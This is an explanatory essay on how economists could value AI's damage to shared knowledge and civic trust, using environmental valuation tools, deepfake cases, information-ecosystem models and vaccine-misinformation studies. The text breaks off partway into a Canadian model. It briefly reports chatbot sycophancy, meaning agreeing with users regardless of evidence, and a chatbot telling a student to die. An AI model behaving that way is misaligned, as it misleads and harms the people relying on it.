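# Putting a money value on AI's harm to public knowledge and civic trust

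## What the harms are and how economists value things without prices

Economists use non-market valuation to assign money values to things nobody buys or sells, such as clean air, a quiet street or an unspoilt coast. They developed many of its methods for environmental damage, and governments use the results when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule or public project. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, raises the question of whether the same methods can value the information people share and their trust in public institutions and one another. *Harms of AI*, an essay by the economist Daron Acemoglu, listed damage to political discourse among the possible social harms of AI, but acknowledged there was no conclusive evidence that these harms were imminent or substantial.

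A case in College Park, Georgia, a city of about 14,000 people, shows what there is to value. On September 6, 2026, someone using an apparently fictitious name posted two pictures on a Facebook page about the city. One shows the mayor, Bianca Motley Broom, talking to a man at a bar during a council retreat, and the other shows her kissing him. The mayor, who is married to someone else, says the kiss is a deepfake, a realistic fabrication made with AI. *AI deepfake accusation in College Park part of national trend, experts say* (Williams, 2026) quotes two academics. One was almost certain the image was forged, because everything except the two figures is in exactly the same place in both pictures. The other thought that certainty would require a forensic examination. By then, people had posted vulgar abuse of the mayor online in response to the image, the council had spent part of a meeting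 on it, and a council member was denying that she had written the account's posts.

The mayor's share of the loss is the easiest to see, because it concerns her reputation, she can name the injury, and she is considering legal action. Each resident lost less, and their loss is harder to describe. The next picture or recording of an official will take more effort to check, and some people won't bother and will believe whatever suits them. Some may decide not to run for office, a danger that one of the academics raised for women in particular. A court can put a figure on the damage to one person's reputation, but there is no plaintiff to bring a claim for these wider losses.

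Large cities have the same problem. On December 4, 2026, the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, denounced a 23-second audio clip as fake. In the clip, a voice like hers disparages immigrants. The man who shared it said that multiple AI sources had verified it, according to *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026). A listener with no other evidence could only weigh the mayor's denial against a stranger's report of what the AI sources had concluded.

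### Two harms and the routes to them

Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability, individually or collectively, to form accurate beliefs and tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, describing risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep a healthy information environment. Civic harm is damage to trust in institutions and fellow citizens, to political participation, or to the working of democracy. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar idea of collective self-determination, which is a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and act on them through institutions that answer to the public.

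The two harms often occur together, as they did in College Park, but either can occur alone. Someone who picks up a false belief about a medicine from a chatbot has suffered an epistemic harm but may trust the government as much as before. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an example of the reverse. Suppose an agency invites public comments and checks every sender's identity. If most people now write with AI help, every comment may be honest, but officials can no longer judge from its polish and length how much the sender knows or cares, so they misread the public.

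Researchers describe several ways AI can cause these harms, the most familiar being persuasion and manipulation. Political operators can use AI to mislead voters deliberately, and a chatbot can do damage unintentionally through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the evidence. Persuasion is not a harm in itself. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, separates persuasion by relevant facts and sound reasoning from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. Şimşek also adopts a distinction from earlier research between outcome harms and process harms. An outcome harm is an effect of the influence, such as a false belief or lost savings. A process harm lies in the means, such as covert or deceptive influence, and can exist before anyone is visibly worse off. The distinction matters for any valuation because a method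 that counts only consequences will value process harm at zero.

A less visible harm can come from reliance on AI. People let it do thinking that they used to do themselves, and they may lose the skill. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, argue that this reliance also affects other people, because what people learn while solving their own problems adds a little to what everyone knows. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) disputes their argument, partly for assuming that AI cannot produce general knowledge of its own.

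AI output can also feed back into the sources that AI systems draw on. One system writes up an event, others take in the text and spread it, and a mistake can then appear to have been independently confirmed. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes this danger and a related one, that knowledge grows more uniform as more of it passes through systems that gather and judge evidence in the same ways.

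AI can also take income from the people who produce news. Publishers pay for reporting, checking, editing and legal responsibility. When a chatbot or search engine summarises their articles, readers have less reason to visit their sites, and the attention and revenue go elsewhere. Şimşek expects that too little original reporting will be produced as a result, and that small and independent outlets will suffer most. This would also leave AI systems with less journalism to draw on.

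The last route is distrust of true evidence. In the summer of 2026 a recording circulated in which a voice attributed to Jeremy Moss, a Michigan state senator running for Congress, says that the whole purpose of his campaign is to secure American support for Israel. Moss called the clip manipulated or fabricated. *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that forensic specialists found no sign of AI in it but could not establish who had made the recording or whether the voice was his. If the recording is genuine, the existence of voice-cloning tools has given him a way to deny it, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. If it is fake, he cannot clear himself. Voters cannot tell which is true, and the misinformation researcher Claire Wardle told Goodwin that such episodes lead people to withdraw from politics altogether.

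Several of these routes arise because plausible fakes have become very easy to make, while checking one still takes time and skill. TechRepublic's *AI Fuels Misinformation in UK's Local Politics* (January 2026) described invented posts that appeared to come from City of York Council in England, including one that asked residents to house asylum seekers. Whoever made the posts needed a few minutes, but every resident who wanted to know the truth had to look for it.

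### Why diffuse harm drops out of risk assessments

Most of the losses in these examples are diffuse harms, which are spread so thinly over many people that any one victim's loss is hard to see or prove. Risk assessments tend to miss these harms, partly because each victim has little reason to complain.

In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm to outsiders therefore appears in the filings only if it could lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost revenue for the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares two incidents from November 2024 that involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's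 filings covered the type of risk raised by the chatbot incident but did not mention damage to the information ecosystem, meaning the producers, channels and users of news and knowledge and the ways they affect one another. Allmendinger and colleagues find this omission nearly universal, and they favour the explanation that harm to the public at large rarely gives any individual a legal claim. They did not measure what the incidents cost the companies, so some companies may have borne costs that they did not disclose.

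Assessors who do want to include diffuse harm face other difficulties. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) identifies problems of salience, attribution and measurement. A chatbot's dangerous answer can be saved for others to inspect, but a slow change in someone's willingness to hear other views leaves no such record. If a person grows more isolated while using an AI assistant, that use may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. Measuring the change also requires choosing an outcome, a starting point and a period. Li and colleagues caution against treating these obstacles as proof that there is no harm, or repeated use of AI as proof that there is.

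Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues judge that the main regulatory frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, also deal largely with harm to individuals and with particular uses, and offer few tools for effects that appear only in the aggregate. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes listing epistemic integrity as a separate category of harm. Assessments would then include the harm, but regulators would still need a way to estimate its size.

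### The economist's toolkit

Decades ago, environmental economists faced the same problem with smoke that economists now face with fabricated recordings. They treat smoke as an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. For example, a steel mill and its customers agree on a price, but the families downwind breathe the fumes. Clean air over a city is a public good, meaning that one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. Because nobody can charge for clean air, it has no market price that could be used to measure the cost of losing it.

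In place of a price, economists ask what money people would trade for the good. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to gain a good or avoid a harm, for example the highest yearly tax a household would accept for a cleaner river. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for losing a good or bearing a harm, for example the smallest payment that would reconcile the household to a dirtier river. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* sets out four cases, which for a river look like this:

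| Change | WTP | WTA |
|---|---|---|
| The river gets cleaner | Most the household would pay to secure the clean-up | Least it would take to go without the clean-up |
| The river gets dirtier | Most it would pay to prevent the pollution | Least it would take to put up with the pollution |

Let u(M, Q) be the household's well-being when its income is M and the river's quality is Q, and let a clean-up raise quality from Q₀ to Q₁. Willingness to pay (WTP) for the clean-up is the amount that solves u(M − WTP, Q₁) = u(M, Q₀), so that after paying, the household is exactly as well off as it was before the clean-up. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the compensation for going without the clean-up that solves u(M + WTA, Q₀) = u(M, Q₁). The two amounts can differ greatly because income limits what a household can pay but not what it might demand.

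Choosing whether to ask people what they would pay or what compensation they would accept also involves a judgment about rights. Economists who ask the people of College Park what they would pay to be able to trust pictures again are treating the damaged state as the one residents are entitled to. If they ask about compensation instead, they assume that residents already had a right to pictures they could trust.

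Use value is the value people get from using a thing, as anglers and swimmers use a river. Non-use value is the value people place on a thing's existence or survival, apart from their own use of it. Someone who will never visit Alaska may still care that its coast stays free of oil. Civic goods plausibly have a good deal of non-use value, since a person who never opens the local newspaper may still want the town to have one.

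Economists can estimate these values by surveying people or by observing their behavior. A stated-preference survey infers value from what people say they would pay or choose, for instance whether they would vote for a $40 tax to clean up a lake. One form, contingent valuation, describes a single change and asks whether the respondent would pay a given sum for it. Another, the choice experiment, asks people to choose between options that differ in several features, including cost. Surveys are among the few methods that can measure non-use value, but economists still disagree about whether answers about imaginary payments mean much. Revealed-preference methods infer value from what people actually do or buy, for instance from how much less they pay for houses beside a smoky road.

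A damage function is a formula that converts an amount of something harmful into an amount of loss, such as an increase in soot into additional deaths per year. Economists convert those deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose that cleaner air would lower each person's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and that each of 100,000 people would pay $50 for it. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. This figure is based on what many people would each pay to reduce a small risk, not on what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

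Original studies are slow and expensive, so analysts often use benefit transfer, which applies a value estimated in one setting to another. For example, a government might use a figure for one lake to value a lake elsewhere. Cost-benefit analysis then adds up a measure's gains and losses in money and compares them, such as the price of filters on a power station against the illness and death they would prevent.

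### From an amount of harm to a decision

To combine these tools, an analyst estimates the amount of harm, puts a value on each unit of it, and uses the result to make a decision. If a measure lowers the harm from H₀ to H₁, and people value avoiding each unit at v, its benefit is (H₀ − H₁) × v, which the decision-maker compares with its cost. With the invented figures above, filters that prevent two expected deaths a year have a benefit of $10 million a year, and are worth having if they cost less than that.

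The same analysis could be applied to College Park's information instead of its air, with a rule that AI companies must label synthetic images in place of the filters. The first difficulty is measuring the amount of harm. Counting fake pictures isn't enough, because the effect of a fake depends on who sees it, who checks it and how institutions respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about synthetic content in general, and proposes assessing its effect on a society's ability to coordinate and respond. The analyst then needs a unit that people can value, such as a false belief avoided, a point on a scale of trust in the council, or a year in which residents can rely on what they see. Each unit would require a different survey and give a different sum.

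If the estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of ten and the value per unit by a factor of five, the benefit could be wrong by a factor of fifty, because the errors multiply. Even an error that large may not change the decision if the cost is very low or very high. An analyst who has no usable value can still work out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. Not every item needs a price, either. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, defines value for money as a balanced judgement that includes costs and benefits that cannot be expressed in money as well as those that can.

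## How far a damaged information ecosystem resembles a polluted environment

Anyone who applies the methods of environmental valuation to AI's effect on public knowledge assumes that fabricated recordings resemble pollutants such as soot in the ways that matter for valuation. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize for work on markets in which some people know more than others, makes this comparison in a 2026 interview, Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*. He says that people with bad information pollute the information environment, while everyone else spends heavily on sorting the good from the bad. Two economic models from 2025 express the same idea in equations.

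### A market for truth and falsehood

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, start from how newspapers have paid for reporting. News is a public good, because readers pass it on to people who never paid for it, so the market alone will produce too little. Newspapers addressed this shortfall by selling their readers' attention to advertisers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet then model what happens to true and false content when platforms and AI companies take some of that attention.

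A producer in this model is anyone who creates content and earns money from visits, such as a newspaper, a broadcaster or a website. Each producer chooses how much true and how much false content to make. False content is cheaper to make because nobody has to investigate or check it. θ (theta) is the cost of a false item as a fraction of the cost of a true one. If a checked story costs $1,000 and an invented one costs $300, θ is 0.3.

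A fraction ω (omega) of readers immediately recognise every falsehood and ignore it. The rest cannot tell true from false, so a false story can attract only them, while a true one can attract any reader. Readers also spend a share λ (lambda) of their search time with an intermediary, such as a chatbot that summarises the news, and producers earn only from the remaining 1 − λ.

Each producer weighs the larger audience for truth against the lower cost of falsehood. Let v_I be the value that discerning readers place on new information and v_U the value that undiscerning readers place on it. Nobody produces falsehood if

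[ωv_I / ((1 − ω)v_U)] × [θ / (1 − θ)] > 1.

When both groups value information equally, this simplifies to ω + θ > 1. If the sum is below one, the false share of new content is

P = 1 − [ωθ / ((1 − ω)(1 − θ))]^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1, governs how much extra reading time extra content attracts.

Suppose that 60% of readers can spot falsehoods and that σ is 0.5, the value used in the paper's graphs. If a false story costs 45% as much to produce as a true one, nobody produces any. At 35%, about a third of new content is false, and at 30%, nearly three-fifths is. The share doesn't reach 100% because discerning readers concentrate on the few true stories left, which makes those stories worth producing. An analyst who studied this market at 45% would find no false stories and could easily conclude that making them a little cheaper would do no harm.

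The model also tracks the stock of true information in circulation. New reporting adds to the stock, while old information steadily loses relevance. Up to a point, a larger stock makes further information cheaper to find and more useful. When the stock is nearly gone, producers have little to build on. A large enough temporary fall can therefore cause the stock to shrink to zero permanently, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call an information collapse.

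### What AI changes in the model

AI enters the model in four ways. The table gives the results for the simple version, in which all readers value new information equally.

| What AI affects | Likely direction | Stock of true information | False share of new content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of processing and passing on information | Up | Could rise or fall | No change |
| Share of readers' time that intermediaries take (λ) | Up | Falls | No change |
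| Relative cost of falsehood (θ) | Down | Falls | Rises |
| Share of readers who can spot falsehood (ω) | Uncertain, probably down | Falls if ω falls | Rises if ω falls |

Greater efficiency has mixed effects because it lowers both the cost of reporting and the reward for it. If everyone learns the news almost at once, being first to find it is worth less. Stiglitz and the economist Sanford Grossman similarly argued in 1980 that if prices in financial markets instantly reflected all useful information, nobody would pay to gather it. AI may let each person draw on a larger share of what society knows while the total shrinks, so people could be better informed at first but worse informed later.

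The loss of visits has no such upside in the model. With the numbers behind the paper's graphs, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the lasting stock of true information by about a fifth, and collapse is the only possible outcome once λ passes roughly 0.5. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose those numbers to draw curves, so they don't show where a real threshold lies. The direction of change has better support. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes AI search as eliminating the traffic that older search engines sent to publishers, and *Civic Information Architecture* (2026) lists the shift from search to AI among the pressures on journalism's income.

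AI makes falsehood cheaper to produce relative to truth because it can write an invented story for almost nothing, while investigating a real one still costs money. Its effect on readers' ability to spot falsehood is less clear, since it helps both forgers and checkers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet presume that forgers gain more, but call this an open question.

Better AI can make matters worse in this model. Mistakes by chatbots currently give people a reason to visit the original source, and that reason weakens as accuracy improves. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026), in *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, add that AI only has to be good enough to draw audiences away from human reporters, even if it cannot replace their original work. They think AI is at that stage now, though they accept that people's advantage in investigation may narrow. If that advantage disappeared, the argument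 would lose much of its force, because AI systems could then gather new facts themselves.

The model leaves out some things that would improve the outlook. Its producers care only about today's profit, so an outlet caught lying loses no future readers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that reputation could matter a great deal, and mention field evidence that worry about AI fakes increases demand for the most trusted outlets. The economist Wei Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, suggests letting readers decide whether checking is worth the effort, instead of assuming that a fixed share can spot a lie. Li also proposes replacing the strict division into true and false with degrees of quality, and including producers who target particular audiences, which could make the outlook worse.

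Li's most important criticism is that without even rough values for θ, ω and λ, nobody can tell how large the effects are or which one matters most. In the Ethosfera interview, Stiglitz places society today in the mixed state, with plenty of good information and plenty of "garbage", and Ventura-Bolet worries that it is heading towards a state with only lies, but these are informed judgements rather than results of the model. Some evidence points the other way. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, quotes a report from Harvard's Ash Center on the 2026 American midterm elections, which found "no standout stories" by late October of deepfakes significantly misleading a group of voters. The finding does not address newspapers' income, but it suggests that fakes that cost very little to make do not necessarily deceive many people quickly.

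The model's main limitation for valuation is that it measures well-being as the amount of true information a typical person can readily use, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet put no price on that amount.

### An index of information pollution

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) takes the comparison with pollution further by modelling a single platform, content producers and consumers. The platform decides how strictly to moderate content and what to promote. Producers then decide what to make, and consumers decide whether to spend resources checking it. AI replaces human labour in low-quality content but only assists it in high-quality content, so cheaper AI lowers the cost of low-quality content more. The result is a "Polluted Information Equilibrium", in which everyone acts in their own interest and society is worse off than it could be.

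Three market failures can keep a damaged information ecosystem from recovering. Producers of poor content do not pay for the harm it does to consumers and to trust. Platforms earn money from engagement, so they may moderate too little and promote too much poor content. Consumers check too little of what they read because someone who exposes a falsehood helps other people but receives nothing for it.

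To track the damage, Zhang and Zhang propose an Information Pollution Index, a weighted sum of four parts. None of the four is directly observable, so each has a stand-in:

| Part of the index | Stand-in | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution density | Low-quality content's share of all views | View counts, and a quality judgement on each item |
| Loss of social welfare | Users' complaints, weighted by severity | Complaint records, and a scale of severity |
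| Decay of trust | How much faster users leave after heavy exposure than after light exposure | Exposure and departures for comparable groups of users |
| Technology risk | Fall in detectors' accuracy on the newest AI models | Repeated tests of detectors |

The platforms own most of these data. The third stand-in is also a weak measure of civic harm, since residents can lose faith in their council and still use Facebook every day.

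Zhang and Zhang have calculated the index only in a computer simulation, with a few hundred artificial producers and consumers. There it had a correlation of −0.84 with social welfare, meaning that welfare was usually lower when the index was higher. Some of that link is automatic, because the index includes the shortfall in welfare. The amount of pollution was also a poor guide to the size of the welfare loss. Across a range of settings, cheaper AI went with much denser pollution but only slightly with lower welfare. A combination of policies produced the highest welfare but barely reduced pollution density, from 0.774 to 0.753, while a technical measure had the best index score but lower welfare.

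The weights are a deeper problem because, in theory, each part's weight depends on how much a change in that part would affect social welfare. To set them, an analyst would already need to know how much society loses when trust declines or falsehood rises, which is what the valuation is supposed to find out. Zhang and Zhang suggest setting the weights with a mixture of theory, data and expert judgement.

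Researchers have come close to measuring the first part. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), fact-checking and research organisations collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 across six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers then judged 500 posts per platform in each country, with widely viewed posts more likely to enter the sample. False or misleading posts made up about 25% of the sample on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn.

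These are shares of posts on contested subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, not of everything people see. People made most of the false posts. AI generated about 24% of those on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube, which is roughly 6% of all the TikTok posts sampled and 2% of the YouTube posts. Only LinkedIn gave the researchers the random sample of posts they had requested, and no platform gave them non-public data. Without the platforms' cooperation, outsiders are unlikely to get the data needed for the second and third parts of the index.

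Even a complete index of false content would miss some of the harm. In the Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model, when an AI company takes readers from publishers, true and false content shrink in the same proportion, so the false share does not change even though people have less to learn from.

### Where the comparison holds

The first argument for treating information like air is that its price leaves out effects on other people, and so is a poor guide to its value. Someone who invents a story about a mayor does not compensate residents for the time they spend working out whether it is true. Good reporting, in contrast, benefits people who don't pay for it. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* cites earlier research finding that a significant share of online news is copied or aggregated, and that copies appear almost instantly, so the outlet that did the reporting earns too little from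 it.

Information is also a shared resource that people can deplete even when each of them acts sensibly. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes one way this could happen. People save time by writing with AI, and the resulting text ends up in the training data for later models. Models trained on earlier models' output can lose accuracy and variety, so widespread use could leave everyone with worse tools. How bad this gets depends on how much AI-written text goes back into training. Both this harm and the loss of reporters resemble overfishing more than smoke, because the problem is that something good is disappearing, which a filter would not fix.

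Checking information is like cleaning up a river. Whoever does it pays for it but everyone benefits, so too little gets done. Hawkes (2026) argues in *Who sifts?* that the institutions which turn information into evidence for public policy are losing funds and credibility just as AI overwhelms them with fluent, unsourced text. Large platforms have also pulled back from fact-checking, but *Civic Information Architecture* attributes this to a wish to reduce their political exposure, so economics is only part of the explanation.

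### Where it breaks down

Falsehood has no standard unit like the tonne of sulphur dioxide, which is the same substance whichever chimney it comes from, even if it does more harm upwind of a city. Science Feedback's 25% figure for TikTok rises to about 43% when abusive posts are included along with "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without stating anything false. The figure also depends on how posts are collected. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) studied the project's first round of data, from spring 2025, and found that the choice of search keywords could add more uncertainty than ordinary sampling error.

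This makes measurement harder, but researchers who keep to one definition and one method can still track changes over time. Science Feedback's two rounds gave broadly similar results for most platforms. Without a common unit, however, analysts cannot set a single price for information pollution like the one governments put on a tonne of carbon dioxide. They will have to value particular outcomes instead, such as a false belief about a vaccine.

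The effect of a piece of information also depends on who reads it. Soot harms some people more than others, but it benefits almost no one. A misleading post about vaccine side effects may frighten a parent out of a vaccination, while a nurse who reads it learns which rumour to answer at the clinic. Researchers therefore can't estimate the harm by simply multiplying the number of false posts by a fixed loss per post. They can still measure the effects on different groups of readers and add them up, though a study of one audience may be of little use for another.

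People adapt to bad information, as they do to bad air. When a family buys an air filter to breathe less smoke, economists count its price as part of the damage from pollution. Time spent checking whether a picture is real should count as damage from bad information for the same reason. But some adaptations also cause harm. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) describes a future in which people discount all digital evidence, even when it is genuine, because checking it costs so much more than faking it. A survey might then find few people deceived by fakes and miss the much larger number who no longer trust any digital evidence.

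Adaptation makes measurement harder because an analyst has to track effort and lost trust as well as false beliefs, and repeat the work as habits change. Producers adapt too. Zhang and Zhang expect a tax on poor content to push innovation towards better content, so a tax rate that was right at first would later be wrong. Bad information may also change the judgement of the people economists ask to value it, which is a harder problem and has no close parallel in air pollution.

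The comparison is weakest where the supposed pollutant is speech. Smoke is an unwanted by-product of making steel, but people who post false claims often believe them and want others to hear them, and some listeners want to hear them too. A platform that removes false posts will also remove some true ones by mistake. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that pollution taxes and tradable permits could lead to censorship or discriminatory enforcement when applied to information, and that a permit scheme would need a cap on pollution, which is very hard to define.

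A researcher can estimate how many people a false claim misled without deciding whether they should have been allowed to hear it. Calculating the net benefit of preventing that harm is harder. An analyst valuing a reduction in smoke subtracts the cost of the filters from the value of the harm avoided, but one valuing a restriction on speech must also subtract the value of whatever people can no longer say or read. That second valuation would be at least as contentious as the first. The difficulty is greatest for taxes on content and orders to remove it, and much smaller for public spending on reporting or fact-checking, which adds to what people can read without removing anything.

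## Damage functions: from false content to measured loss

To price the harm from a false post, an analyst has to trace it to an outcome people care about, such as a death. Air-pollution analysts have long done this for soot, step by step. A few researchers have tried something similar for false and misleading claims about vaccines.

### How analysts price dirty air

Suppose a regulator wants to know what the soot from a power station costs. Engineers measure how much soot leaves the chimney. Atmospheric models use wind and chemistry data to predict how much it raises the concentration of fine particles in each district, and census data show how many people live there and so breathe the particles.

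The next step is a dose-response function, which links exposure to illness and death. The evidence comes from studies that follow large groups of people for years. In the best known, published in 1993, researchers at Harvard tracked about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest. Analysts commonly put results like this into the formula

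deaths avoided = D × (1 − e^(−βΔC)),

where D is the yearly number of deaths in the exposed population, ΔC is the fall in concentration, e is the constant 2.718 and β (beta) is the strength of the effect.

Suppose death rates rise by 8% for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, which makes β about 0.0077. In a city with 8,000 deaths a year, filters that lower the concentration by 1 microgram would prevent about 61 of them. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the filters are worth about $610 million a year. Nobody can identify the 61 people, but each number in the calculation is supported by separate evidence, so a critic can dispute one and accept the rest.

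### The same chain for information

The counterpart for information is

loss = N × b × s × h × v.

| Factor | Meaning for information | Counterpart for air |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of times people see the content | Concentration and number of people breathing it |
| b | Change in belief or intention per exposure | None |
| s | Share of changed beliefs that change behaviour | None |
| h | Harm per changed act, such as deaths per missed vaccination | Dose-response function |
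| v | Value per unit of harm | Value of a statistical life |

Two of the factors, belief and action, have no counterpart in estimates of harm from soot, which damages lungs whatever people believe. A false claim about a vaccine causes illness only if someone believes it enough to act on it, so an estimate of harm from false information can go wrong at two more steps.

The formula also counts harm only when false content changes what people do. If a claim misleads a thousand people and none of them does anything differently, the loss is zero. The loss is also zero when someone stops trusting the health service but still turns up for appointments. Most civic harm would need a separate calculation.

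### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand made the most detailed attempt to quantify the first two factors. They estimated how much stories linked on Facebook lowered Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine between January and March 2021. The stories predate ChatGPT, so the results concern how content causes harm, not AI's part in it.

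VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two experiments that the researchers ran first. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. They said how willing they were to get vaccinated before and after seeing the post. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the second experiment, 10,122 people went through the same procedure with 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely.

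A separate group rated the headlines for how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted they were, and for whether they suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted how far a headline lowered vaccination intentions. Once the researchers accounted for this, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

The researchers then used these ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that Facebook users had shared publicly more than 100 times. Facebook's data showed how many people had seen each link. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the links received 2.7 billion views in total, but only about 8.7 million of those views (0.3%) were of links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation.

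Multiplying the formula's first two factors gives a rough check on the result for flagged links. If each of 8.7 million views lowers the viewer's chance of intending to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, about 130,000 fewer people intend to. Spread over Facebook's 233 million American users, that is a fall of about 0.06 percentage points, close to the published estimate of 0.05.

Stories that cast doubt on the vaccine but that fact-checkers had not flagged had an effect of 2.28 points per user, about 46 times that of the flagged links, according to CIDRAP's *Study*. Each of these stories was less persuasive than a flagged falsehood, but far more people saw them. One *Chicago Tribune* headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a vaccine and that federal health officials were investigating. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the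 flagged links together.

An analyst who priced only false content would therefore have counted about 2% of the effect. Pricing the rest is also a problem, because the formula leaves out what readers gained from those stories. Many were accurate, and readers might reasonably want to know about a suspected side effect. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) reports that Allen, Watts and Rand call the choice between free expression and preventing harm "an extremely challenging normative question".

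Other experiments suggest that b is small, possibly below 1.5 points. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which a single true or false item about vaccination did not significantly change people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. These results don't rule out a fall of 1.5 points, which takes thousands of participants to detect. In a trial in Britain and the United States, people who saw misinformation became around 6% less likely to intend to get vaccinated, according to the review *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*. They had seen five posts, so the effect of each was probably a little over 1%. In a consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*,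 the American Psychological Association judges the average effect on intentions to be small. Even a small effect can add up to a large one over 2.7 billion views, so the estimate of exposure matters a great deal.

### From intentions to vaccinations

Allen, Watts and Rand also estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical stories. MIT Sloan describes the analysis as exploratory, and Allen called the figure a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in an interview with Penn Engineering.

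A fall of 2.28 points among 233 million users comes to about 5.3 million lost intentions to get vaccinated. For that to mean 3 million fewer people vaccinated, s has to be about 0.56, meaning that a little over half of the lost intentions would otherwise have become vaccinations. If s were 0.25, the estimate would be 1.3 million people, and if it were 0.8, it would be 4.2 million. This step is easy to skip, as when Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, quotes Allen as saying that people who saw the content were "2.3 percentage points less likely to get vaccinated", although the experiments measured only intentions.

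The estimate also depends on how well the experiments match ordinary Facebook use. A paid participant who has just read a headline may take in more of it than someone scrolling past. The average user saw about 12 vaccine links in the three months, but the experiments measured the effect of one headline at a time, and the calculation adds these effects together. The tenth alarming story may have less effect than the first, or more if repetition makes the danger seem real.

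The figure of 3 million could be too high. Participants stated their intentions minutes after seeing a post, but in early 2021 most Americans had to wait weeks or months for a dose, and some of those put off by a headline in January will have forgotten it by April. If Facebook had hidden the story about the doctor, some users would still have heard it on television or from a friend. The figure could also be too low, because the data covered only links and left out videos, photographs and text posts, as VaccineNation points out.

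Better evidence on s would compare exposure with actual vaccinations, but there is much less of it. The systematic review of vaccine misinformation found 29 studies that connected misinformation with hesitancy or negative views of vaccines, but only four that connected it with lower uptake. In *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher and Bryden (2024) model the American epidemic, including exposure to antivaccine tweets, hesitancy and vaccination. They conclude that exposure lowered vaccination rates. Exposure was not randomly assigned, so that conclusion depends on whether their model accounts for everything else that made some places more hesitant than others.

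### A model of vaccine refusal in Canada

The Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) extends the chain to deaths and hospital bills. The Council, which convenes expert panels on scientific questions, wrote the report for a federal ministry. The report's expert panel commissioned an agent-based model, which simulates many individual people, each with an age, a sex, a province and a level of willingness to get vaccinated. In each week from March 1 to November 30, 2021, every simulated person had some chance of catching COVID-19, going to hospital or dying, and the chance was higher for the unvaccinated.

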